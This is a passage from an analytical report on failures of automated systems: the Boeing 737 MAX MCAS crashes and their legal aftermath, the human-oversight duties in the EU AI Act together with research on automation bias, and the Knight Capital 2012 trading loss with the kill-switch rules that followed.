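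Finally, the override must be powerful enough to undo what the system has already done. By the end of Flight 610, the first officer could not hold the nose up even by pulling with 103 lb (46 kg) of force. On Flight 302, the kill switch stopped the software but did not reverse its effects, so the crew still could not recover.

### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS in three ways.

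| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Uses one | Activates only if both agree |
| Repetition | Activates again while the reading stays high | Activates once for each high reading |
| Strength | Repeated activations can overpower the control column | Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column |

Boeing said that the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". Comparing the sensors would probably have been enough to prevent both crashes, because the readings differed by 21 degrees in one and 59 in the other. With only two sensors, the software cannot identify the faulty one, so it has to switch itself off when they disagree, which is a small loss because a flight almost never needs it.

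All three changes are pre-set limits, so they work even if the pilots misunderstand what is happening. They also show that a safer design was available. The plane already had the second sensor, which would be strong evidence for a victim who had to propose a reasonable alternative design in a product liability case. Besides changing the software, Boeing updated the manuals, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

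### How much the crews and airlines contributed

KNKT criticised the crew, Lion Air and engineers as well as Boeing. The first officer of Flight 610 could not recall the steps for unreliable airspeed or find the checklist quickly, and his training records showed years of trouble handling the aircraft. Lion Air had responded with extra briefings, which did not work. The crew did not discuss the previous day's faults before take-off and never declared an emergency. Doing so might have spared them the changes of heading. Engineers had also skipped part of a required test. The report listed nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors.

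Investigators disagreed much more about Flight 302. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, and the head of the investigation criticised Boeing for not disclosing its problems early, according to Africanews (2022). The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report. It thought the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The NTSB (2023) later raised further objections to the findings.

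Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* acknowledges that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the crash, but reports that some of those involved thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, says in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have explored why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

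That last phrase is unfair to a crew that did find and use the cut-out switches. But the pilots left the engines near take-off power, which made the hand wheel harder to turn, and they probably restored power to the trim motor, against the directive. The captain had flown 8,122 hours, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, so inexperience does not obviously explain his part in this. Lauber is right that such errors should be explained, if only because other crews may repeat them.

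The crews' mistakes helped cause the crashes, but they do not excuse the design. The NTSB replied to this kind of argument in 2019 by pointing out that designers are supposed to limit the consequences of human error. It stressed that it was examining Boeing's assumptions, not judging the pilots. If three crews in a row fail to behave as a safety assessment predicts, the assessment is probably wrong about pilots in general. Boeing should have tested for mistakes made under that kind of pressure.

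### The criminal case against Boeing

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. As with Cruise, the alleged crime was deceiving a regulator, and prosecutors did not charge Boeing with causing the deaths.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Boeing admits responsibility and signs a deferred prosecution agreement |
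| March 2022 | A jury acquits the test pilot Mark Forkner |
| May 2024 | Prosecutors say Boeing has breached the agreement |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | A judge rejects the plea deal |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors and Boeing sign a non-prosecution agreement |
| November 2025 | The judge dismisses the charge |
| March 2026 | An appeals court rejects the families' challenges |
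| May 2026 | The appeals court refuses to rehear the case |

Under the 2021 agreement Boeing had to pay about $2.5 billion. Most of it, $1.77 billion, was compensation for airlines. The victims' families received $500 million, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to operate at lower speeds. The FAA officials the employees dealt with, who decided what training pilots needed, did not know this when they approved removing MCAS from the training requirements. In 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that those who died were victims of the alleged crime, because better-informed officials would have required training that could have prevented the crashes.

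Forkner had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX and was the only person prosecutors charged. In a 2016 message to a colleague, he wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the extension and that he was a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him of fraud in less than two hours.

Boeing had admitted that its employees deceived the FAA, but a jury was not convinced that Forkner, the most prominent of them, had committed fraud. The two outcomes are not strictly inconsistent, because Boeing's admission did not bind Forkner and prosecutors had to prove his intent beyond reasonable doubt. No individual was convicted over either crash.

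Boeing's agreement required it to set up a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Prosecutors concluded in 2024 that it had failed to do so, which exposed it to trial on the original charge. It agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal, partly over how the two sides would select an independent monitor. The Justice Department then chose to drop the charge. Fortune (2025) reports that in return Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and that it could choose its own compliance consultant.

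The families argued that dropping the case was against the public interest. O'Connor shared that concern but decided he could not block the dismissal, because prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons. The Fifth Circuit held that federal law gives victims a right to be consulted and treated fairly, but does not let an appeals court review whether a dismissal was wise. The court refused to reconsider (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, but that threat is less convincing now that Boeing has broken the first agreement and avoided a conviction.

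### Settlements and verdicts

The families did better in the civil courts. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, so the families no longer had to prove that the design was defective or argue about the pilots' mistakes. In exchange, they gave up their claims for punitive damages. Boeing settled nearly all of the lawsuits over the two crashes on confidential terms, according to La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026), so the total it has paid is unknown.

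Juries in Chicago have decided three of the remaining cases, all from Flight 302. They awarded $28.45 million to a victim's widower in November 2025, $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, 24, in May 2026, and $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a UN employee, in August 2026. Each jury decided only how much Boeing should pay.

Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had also led the families' challenge to the dismissal of the criminal case. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that at the August trial she heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time. Because of that admission, the jury did not have to divide fault between Boeing, the airline and the pilots, whereas the Miami jury had to divide it between Tesla and George McGee. But it also could not award punitive damages, which made up most of what Tesla was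 ordered to pay.

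## Europe's duty of human oversight, and whether oversight works

Pilots could switch off the software that brought down two Boeing 737 MAXs, but the design gave them little chance of recognising the failure in time. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is meant to prevent that kind of problem. It requires developers ("providers" in the Act) to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand, overrule and stop them. Some high-risk systems stand alone, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

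### What the developer has to make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable its human overseer to do:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on its output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
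5. interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The fourth item is an override and the fifth is a kill switch. The cut-out switches on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 would not meet the "safe state" condition, because they left the plane trimmed nose-down.

The developer can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch.

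A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it. If each independently missed 30% of false matches, both would miss only 9%. But if both trust the same confident-looking result, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second check will add much less. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

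### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

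Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But Article 26 gives a victim no right to see the logs, and six months is short for someone who only later suspects unfair treatment.

Deployers do not have to comply with any of this yet. The duties for hiring and credit systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

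| Type of high-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers both Article 14 and Article 26. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, some systems will have even longer, because the Act has a grace period, clarified by the Omnibus, for those already on the market.

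### A reviewer with two minutes per applicant

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for planning oversight, gives the example of software that evaluates recorded job interviews. One module transcribes the applicant's answers. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

Suppose a retailer buys such a system and gives a reviewer two minutes to approve or change each result. She reviews 210 applicants in seven hours. Each recording lasts ten minutes, so she cannot watch any of them in full.

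| Requirement | What the reviewer has | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A half-day course, with no figures on how often scores are wrong or for whom | Probably not |
| Watch for over-reliance | A warning on the screen | Perhaps |
| Interpret the output | A score of 62, with no reasons | Probably not |
| Disregard or reverse the output | An override button, with a form to fill in each time | Formally, yes |
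| Stop the system | A button that sends all applications to staff instead | Yes |
| Confirmation by two people | Nothing | Not required, as the software does not identify anyone from biometric data |
| Competence, training, authority and support | Authority to overrule the score, but too little time to check it | Not on support |

The retailer could contest the last point, because neither article sets a minimum time per case and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A regulator could answer that "necessary support" must include enough time to do the job. Its case would be much easier if the developer had instructed reviewers to watch the recording, because the retailer would then be breaking its duty to follow the developer's instructions. Developers could therefore help a great deal by stating how long a proper check takes, but those that want to sell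 their system as a way to save time have a reason not to.

### Who is at fault when oversight fails

The developer is mainly at fault if the score comes without the information needed to interpret it, because Article 16 makes the developer responsible for meeting the design requirements. The deployer is at fault if the reviewer has too little time, training or authority. The retailer in the example probably both bought a poorly designed system and staffed the review badly, but only the bad staffing is clearly its own breach.

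It is harder to say who is at fault if the design and staffing are good but the reviewer is careless. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 imposes a duty on the reviewer personally. The deployer might have met its own duties under the Act, but an injured person could still argue under national law that the deployer is vicariously liable for the reviewer's mistake.

A company that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook*, a compliance guide. A rejected applicant seeking compensation would probably have to rely on discrimination law, since the EU's revised Product Liability Directive mainly covers injury and damage to property.

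Even then, it would be hard to prove that the reviewer deferred too much to the software. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that proof requires some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In hiring, people disagree about that. The developer may have tested the system against a statistical measure of fairness, but the reviewer has to protect applicants' rights under EU discrimination law, which depends more on context and judges' intuition. So the retailer could often claim that its reviewer agreed with the software because she thought it was right.

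### What earlier experiments found

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error caused by over-reliance. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and in an error of commission, she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Better software can make both more likely, because checking it seems less worthwhile. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. When the AI was good, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones, according to the summary in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). The experienced recruiters benefited more from lower-quality AI.

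*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the human made the final decision, as Article 14's overseer normally would.

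The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
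| Classifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment over the software's. This is a problem for oversight, because companies tend to automate tasks that software does better than people.

A diligent reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 of 200 applicants. The reviewer corrects 5 of those errors but wrongly reverses 10 of the 190 correct results, so the total number of errors rises from 10 to 15.

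These averages weight all errors in a task equally, but the law is mostly aimed at serious ones, so the averages do not show whether oversight is worth having. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy but catches the worst mistakes might still serve the purpose of Article 14.

### What newer studies found

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older predictive software, so newer models might have changed the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because it relies on only 171 results. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers.

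Fairness needs separate evidence, since a reviewer can be accurate on average and still let discrimination through. In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study, 528 Americans chose three of five job candidates to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched their work histories for quality. Participants had four minutes to read all the résumés, or about a minute for each qualified candidate, similar to the time pressure in real hiring. They first chose without help, and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. For high-status jobs, the results were:

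| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted severe bias only slightly, and even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations first shifted choices about 13 percentage points away from racial stereotypes.

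The participants were recruited online, and the candidates were so evenly matched that following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. No single choice was obviously wrong, so the discrimination appeared only in the totals, which an individual reviewer never sees. A company that checks each decision but never looks at the totals could easily miss it.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by European Commission researchers with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some had no AI support, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers paid participants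 according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. But they were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. They had favoured women when working without AI, but favoured men when using the discriminatory AI. They also overrode the fair AI in ways that fitted their own preferences, and bias by nationality remained.

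This result raises doubts about Article 14 because the researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. If that explicit warning made no difference, a general reminder about automation bias probably won't do much in the retailer's office. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

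The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The retailer's override form is therefore a weakness, even though it looks like a safeguard. At 210 applicants a day, a reviewer who fills it in often will fall behind.

People do not always over-rely on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice led them to switch to a wrong answer in only 4% to 9% of cases, depending on the group. Asking reviewers to make their own judgment first might therefore help, although the study did not test this directly.

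Lending provides the best evidence that oversight can work. In a field experiment, Tian Lu of Arizona State University compared loan officers who could see an algorithm's main reasons with others who could not. Officers who saw the reasons were right more often when they disagreed with the algorithm, though they did not disagree much more often, Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). They noticed when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other, and they approved qualified borrowers it would have rejected without approving many more bad loans. The officers and the algorithm together did better than either alone, but decisions got worse when officers disagreed too much.

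*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to data. The retailer's reviewer, by contrast, sees no reasons for the software's output and has no time to learn anything about the applicant that the software did not already take into account.

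### Ben Green's argument that oversight rules do harm

Some scholars think requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches fail, for different reasons.

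Organisations can easily avoid a rule against solely automated decisions by paying someone to approve whatever the machine produces. People who have discretion to overrule the machine often do it badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Policies that call for meaningful human involvement do not define it. The usual requirements are that the person has authority to overrule the system, understands it and thinks independently. Green argues that each of these is either hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions.

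Green's second claim is that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems acceptable. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed the use of a secret risk score in sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. When critics objected to an algorithm that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, the county stressed that supervisors could overrule it. Having a human involved makes it easier to avoid asking whether the algorithm should be used at all. If something then goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision, whom Elish would call a moral crumple zone.

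The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, shares part of this concern. Its *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) warns that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

Green was writing about the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, and the final law addresses some of the criticism. It places the main duties on companies and public bodies, which should make it harder for them to blame a badly supported reviewer. Oversight is also only one of several requirements, so adding a human overseer should not by itself make a bad system lawful. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the other requirements are applied.

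But a regulator can quickly check that a company has a named reviewer, a training certificate and a stop button, while finding out whether the reviewer catches errors takes much more work. Companies may therefore do well on the easy checks even if their reviewers miss errors. The reviewer's signature would still be on the decision, and it would be as tempting to blame her as to blame the Tempe operator for inattention.

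Green's claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight now looks too broad. Even the evidence in the 2021 article was mixed, since one study found that staff in Allegheny County had overridden many of the algorithm's errors. The lending studies add further exceptions and suggest that oversight works under fairly specific conditions, which legislators cannot assume will exist.

### Testing the overseer as well as the software

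Green proposes that a government agency should justify using an algorithm in writing before it does so, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Without good evidence that people could oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to leave it out of the decision rather than let it decide alone.

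The retailer could run such a test cheaply by mixing 100 past applications with known scoring errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many she corrects. It would also have to count the correct scores she changes, since a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every error. If she found 20 of the 100 errors at two minutes per applicant and 70 at fifteen, the retailer would know that she misses 50 more errors in the shorter time. Laux and Ruschemeier's problem limits this approach, because people may disagree about which scores are wrong. The test would work well for a faulty transcript, but less so for a judgement about character.

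If the reviewer spent fifteen minutes on each applicant to check them properly, she could see only 28 a day instead of 210. She would miss most errors if she picked those 28 at random, so the retailer would have to choose which applicants to send her, such as those just below the pass mark. Someone else would need to compare results across all applicants to find bias that no single case reveals.

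The main argument for institutional review is that a committee can see patterns across cases and has the authority to withdraw the system, while an individual reviewer usually lacks both that view and that authority. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend moving from reliance on individuals to a system of oversight, with clear guidelines on when to override the software and regular monitoring of the outcomes. Lu also wants banks to set rules for overrides and review their effects. A committee can still fail, particularly if its members want the software to succeed.

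A human reviewer can also help someone contest a decision, even if she does little to improve accuracy in routine cases. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to request human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this right puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, that many of them lack the knowledge or means to use it, and that the reviewer may decide no better than the machine.

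The second objection is weaker when the applicant can supply new information. If the software misheard her answers because of her accent, she can point that out, and a reviewer can listen to the recording. Few applicants will complain, so the reviewer can spend much longer than two minutes on each complaint. But the applicant needs to know that software scored her and roughly why she was rejected, so the duty to inform her matters. She is unlikely to discover that the software gives lower scores to everyone with her accent unless the retailer or a regulator checks.

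## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes without a procedure for stopping

On 1 August 2012, software at the New Jersey brokerage Knight Capital made an average of about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes, too fast for anyone to review each one. Almost all of the trades were mistakes. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but they did not know the cause, and Knight had never told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. The mistake cost more than $460 million and nearly destroyed the company.

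Knight, which accounted for about 10% of trading in American listed shares, both developed and deployed the software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, published its findings on the incident in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

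### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

The fault was in SMARS, the software that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. SMARS received a "parent" order, such as an instruction to buy 1,000 shares, and split it into smaller "child" orders depending on how many shares were available. It had to count the shares bought so far in order to stop buying at 1,000.

An old function called Power Peg had lost its counter, and a series of oversights brought it back into use:

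1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the software. It did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. To activate it, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old.
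4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
5. On 1 August orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers processed them correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

The eighth server kept sending child orders after the customers had all their shares. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. The 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 trades per order.

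SMARS ran its code exactly as written, and a programmer who tested the old code could have predicted the result, so Matthias's argument about machines that learn does not apply here.

### The warnings before the opening

Knight had about an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. At 8:01 that morning, while SMARS was processing a separate batch of pre-market orders, an internal system began to e-mail a group of employees about an error called "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them, so nobody acted. The e-mails would have been a good clue, since Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, but staff did not use them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

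Knight had also had an earlier warning about its controls in general. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It added safeguards to the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### The repair that spread the fault

The unwanted positions appeared in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from. The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market.

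In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so those seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The guess was understandable, because the new code had gone live that morning and returning to the previous version is a common way to fix a bad update. The SEC did not estimate how much the removal added to the loss.

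The team tried to repair SMARS, which could work only if their diagnosis was right, while disconnecting it would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight needed "clear guidance" on when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, a technician would have had to decide on the spot whether to cut off software that handled at least 1% of US share trading, and many would hesitate to do that before understanding the problem.

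### What an automatic limit could have done

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Together, these positions came to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, which the software would have passed in about 0.8 seconds at that average rate.

That limit did not stop the orders because Knight had not connected it to any control that could block them. Staff relied on a monitoring tool called PMON, which showed positions only after trades had happened. PMON did not display the limits or send alerts, so whoever was watching had to know each limit from memory. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

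Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of the positions. If it had lost the same percentage after an earlier stop, the results would have been roughly as follows:

| Time until the software stops | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

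These figures are based on a constant trading speed, but trading probably sped up once more servers were running Power Peg. Smaller positions would also have been easier to sell without moving prices. An early stop would therefore probably have cost even less than the table shows.

A person with a kill switch and clear permission to use it could have prevented most of the loss. But Knight would still have lost about $10 million even if that person had noticed the problem, decided to act and disconnected SMARS within a minute. An automatic limit could have blocked the orders in the first seconds, before anyone understood the numbers on the screen.

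The $2 million limit might have been too low for this purpose, because ordinary business could have triggered it often. Knight could have set a higher limit, such as $100 million, which would have stopped the software after about 41 seconds. A better check, which the SEC suggested, was to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This takes little guesswork about what amount is dangerous, because Knight should never trade more shares for a customer than the customer ordered. Knight knew how to build such controls, since it already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when they hit their profit-and-loss limits.

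### Who bore the loss

Most of the loss fell on Knight and its shareholders. The company reported a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million from the event and related costs, and wrote down its goodwill and other intangible assets by another $143 million. In a filing published by Mondo Visione, it acknowledged there had been "substantial doubt" about its survival.

Six financial firms invested $400 million in Knight five days after the error (Knight Capital, 2012). In return they received shares that they could convert into a 73% stake, according to the Times Colonist's *Knight given lifeline after stock glitch*. The share price fell by about 75% in two days, wiping out more than $750 million, according to Saxena White's *Knight Capital Group, Inc*. Saxena White represented shareholders who sued Knight and some of its senior executives for allegedly misleading them about the company's controls. The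 shareholders settled for $13 million, less than 2% of the value lost.

Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some people paid too much or sold for too little, while others got a bargain. Knight said its own clients were not harmed, according to The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012).

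The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). It cancelled only trades at prices at least 30% above or below the opening price. Someone who paid 25% above the opening price therefore had to keep the trade, and would have struggled to sue Knight for negligence, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. But cancelling every trade would have rescued Knight at the expense of people who had dealt with it in good faith, whereas the narrow rule left most of the cost with Knight, which had caused it.

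The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of what the error had cost it. It also censured the company and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It did not sanction any individual in the order. The chief executive, Thomas Joyce, kept his job until July 2013, after Knight merged with Getco, one of its rescuers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

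The SEC criticised Knight for not requiring a second person to check the work, and did not name the technician who missed the eighth server. The technician would have been easy to blame, as Rafaela Vasquez was in Tempe. The comparison is imperfect because nobody died at Knight and the SEC was enforcing a rule that applies to brokers rather than their technicians.

### A duty to have controls

The SEC had adopted that rule, known as Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule, less than two years earlier in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous or duplicate orders, as well as orders that would put a customer or the whole firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify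 every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The case against Knight was the first brought under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC did not need to show that anyone had intended the trades. It found that Knight had violated the rule "willfully", which in securities law means that a company knew what it was doing, even if it did not know that this broke a rule. The violation began in July 2011, when the rule took effect, a year before the error.

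The rule does not require a guilty mind, unlike the offence in the Law Commission's example of software that sends false claims to investors. People at Knight chose which controls to build, even though nobody chose what SMARS did. The rule still does not impose strict liability, because a broker whose reasonable controls happened to fail would have a defence.

The certification that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 was less successful. It stated that the company had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. The bigger problem was that he and the eight senior employees who had given him similar assurances believed Knight was complying. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The certification gave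 the chief executive a reason to ask questions, but he could not learn from that review about a risk nobody had considered.

### The stop controls that traders must have now

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force in 2012, so Knight mainly failed to follow an existing law. The European Union has since adopted more detailed requirements in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Several of these requirements would have been useful at Knight.

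| EU requirement | What it does | How it might have helped Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Review of changes | A designated person reviews any important change to the software beforehand | Might have led someone to check all eight servers |
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and excessive numbers of messages | The limit on messages could have stopped the flood of small orders |
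| Execution throttle | Disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on | Could have interrupted Power Peg's loop |
| Real-time alerts | Warn staff within five seconds | Staff could have known when the positions were about $12 million |
| Kill functionality | Immediately cancels any or all orders that have not yet led to a trade | Could have withdrawn waiting orders, but not reversed trades |

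The last of these is a legal duty to have a kill switch, which is still mostly at the proposal stage for AI developers. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a "single decision" must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them. This does not require one button connected to everything. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, which Knight's staff could not quickly do.

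ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses the kind of error that occurred in Power Peg. ESMA expects firms to check the combined size of child orders against the parent order, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms. A firm that trades with another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for following the rules, and must be able to switch the algorithm off without that company's consent. ESMA also notes that AI used for trading is not "high-risk" under the AI Act, so the Act's duty of human oversight does not apply to it. The trading rules are more specific in any case, because they require automatic blocks as well as human monitoring.

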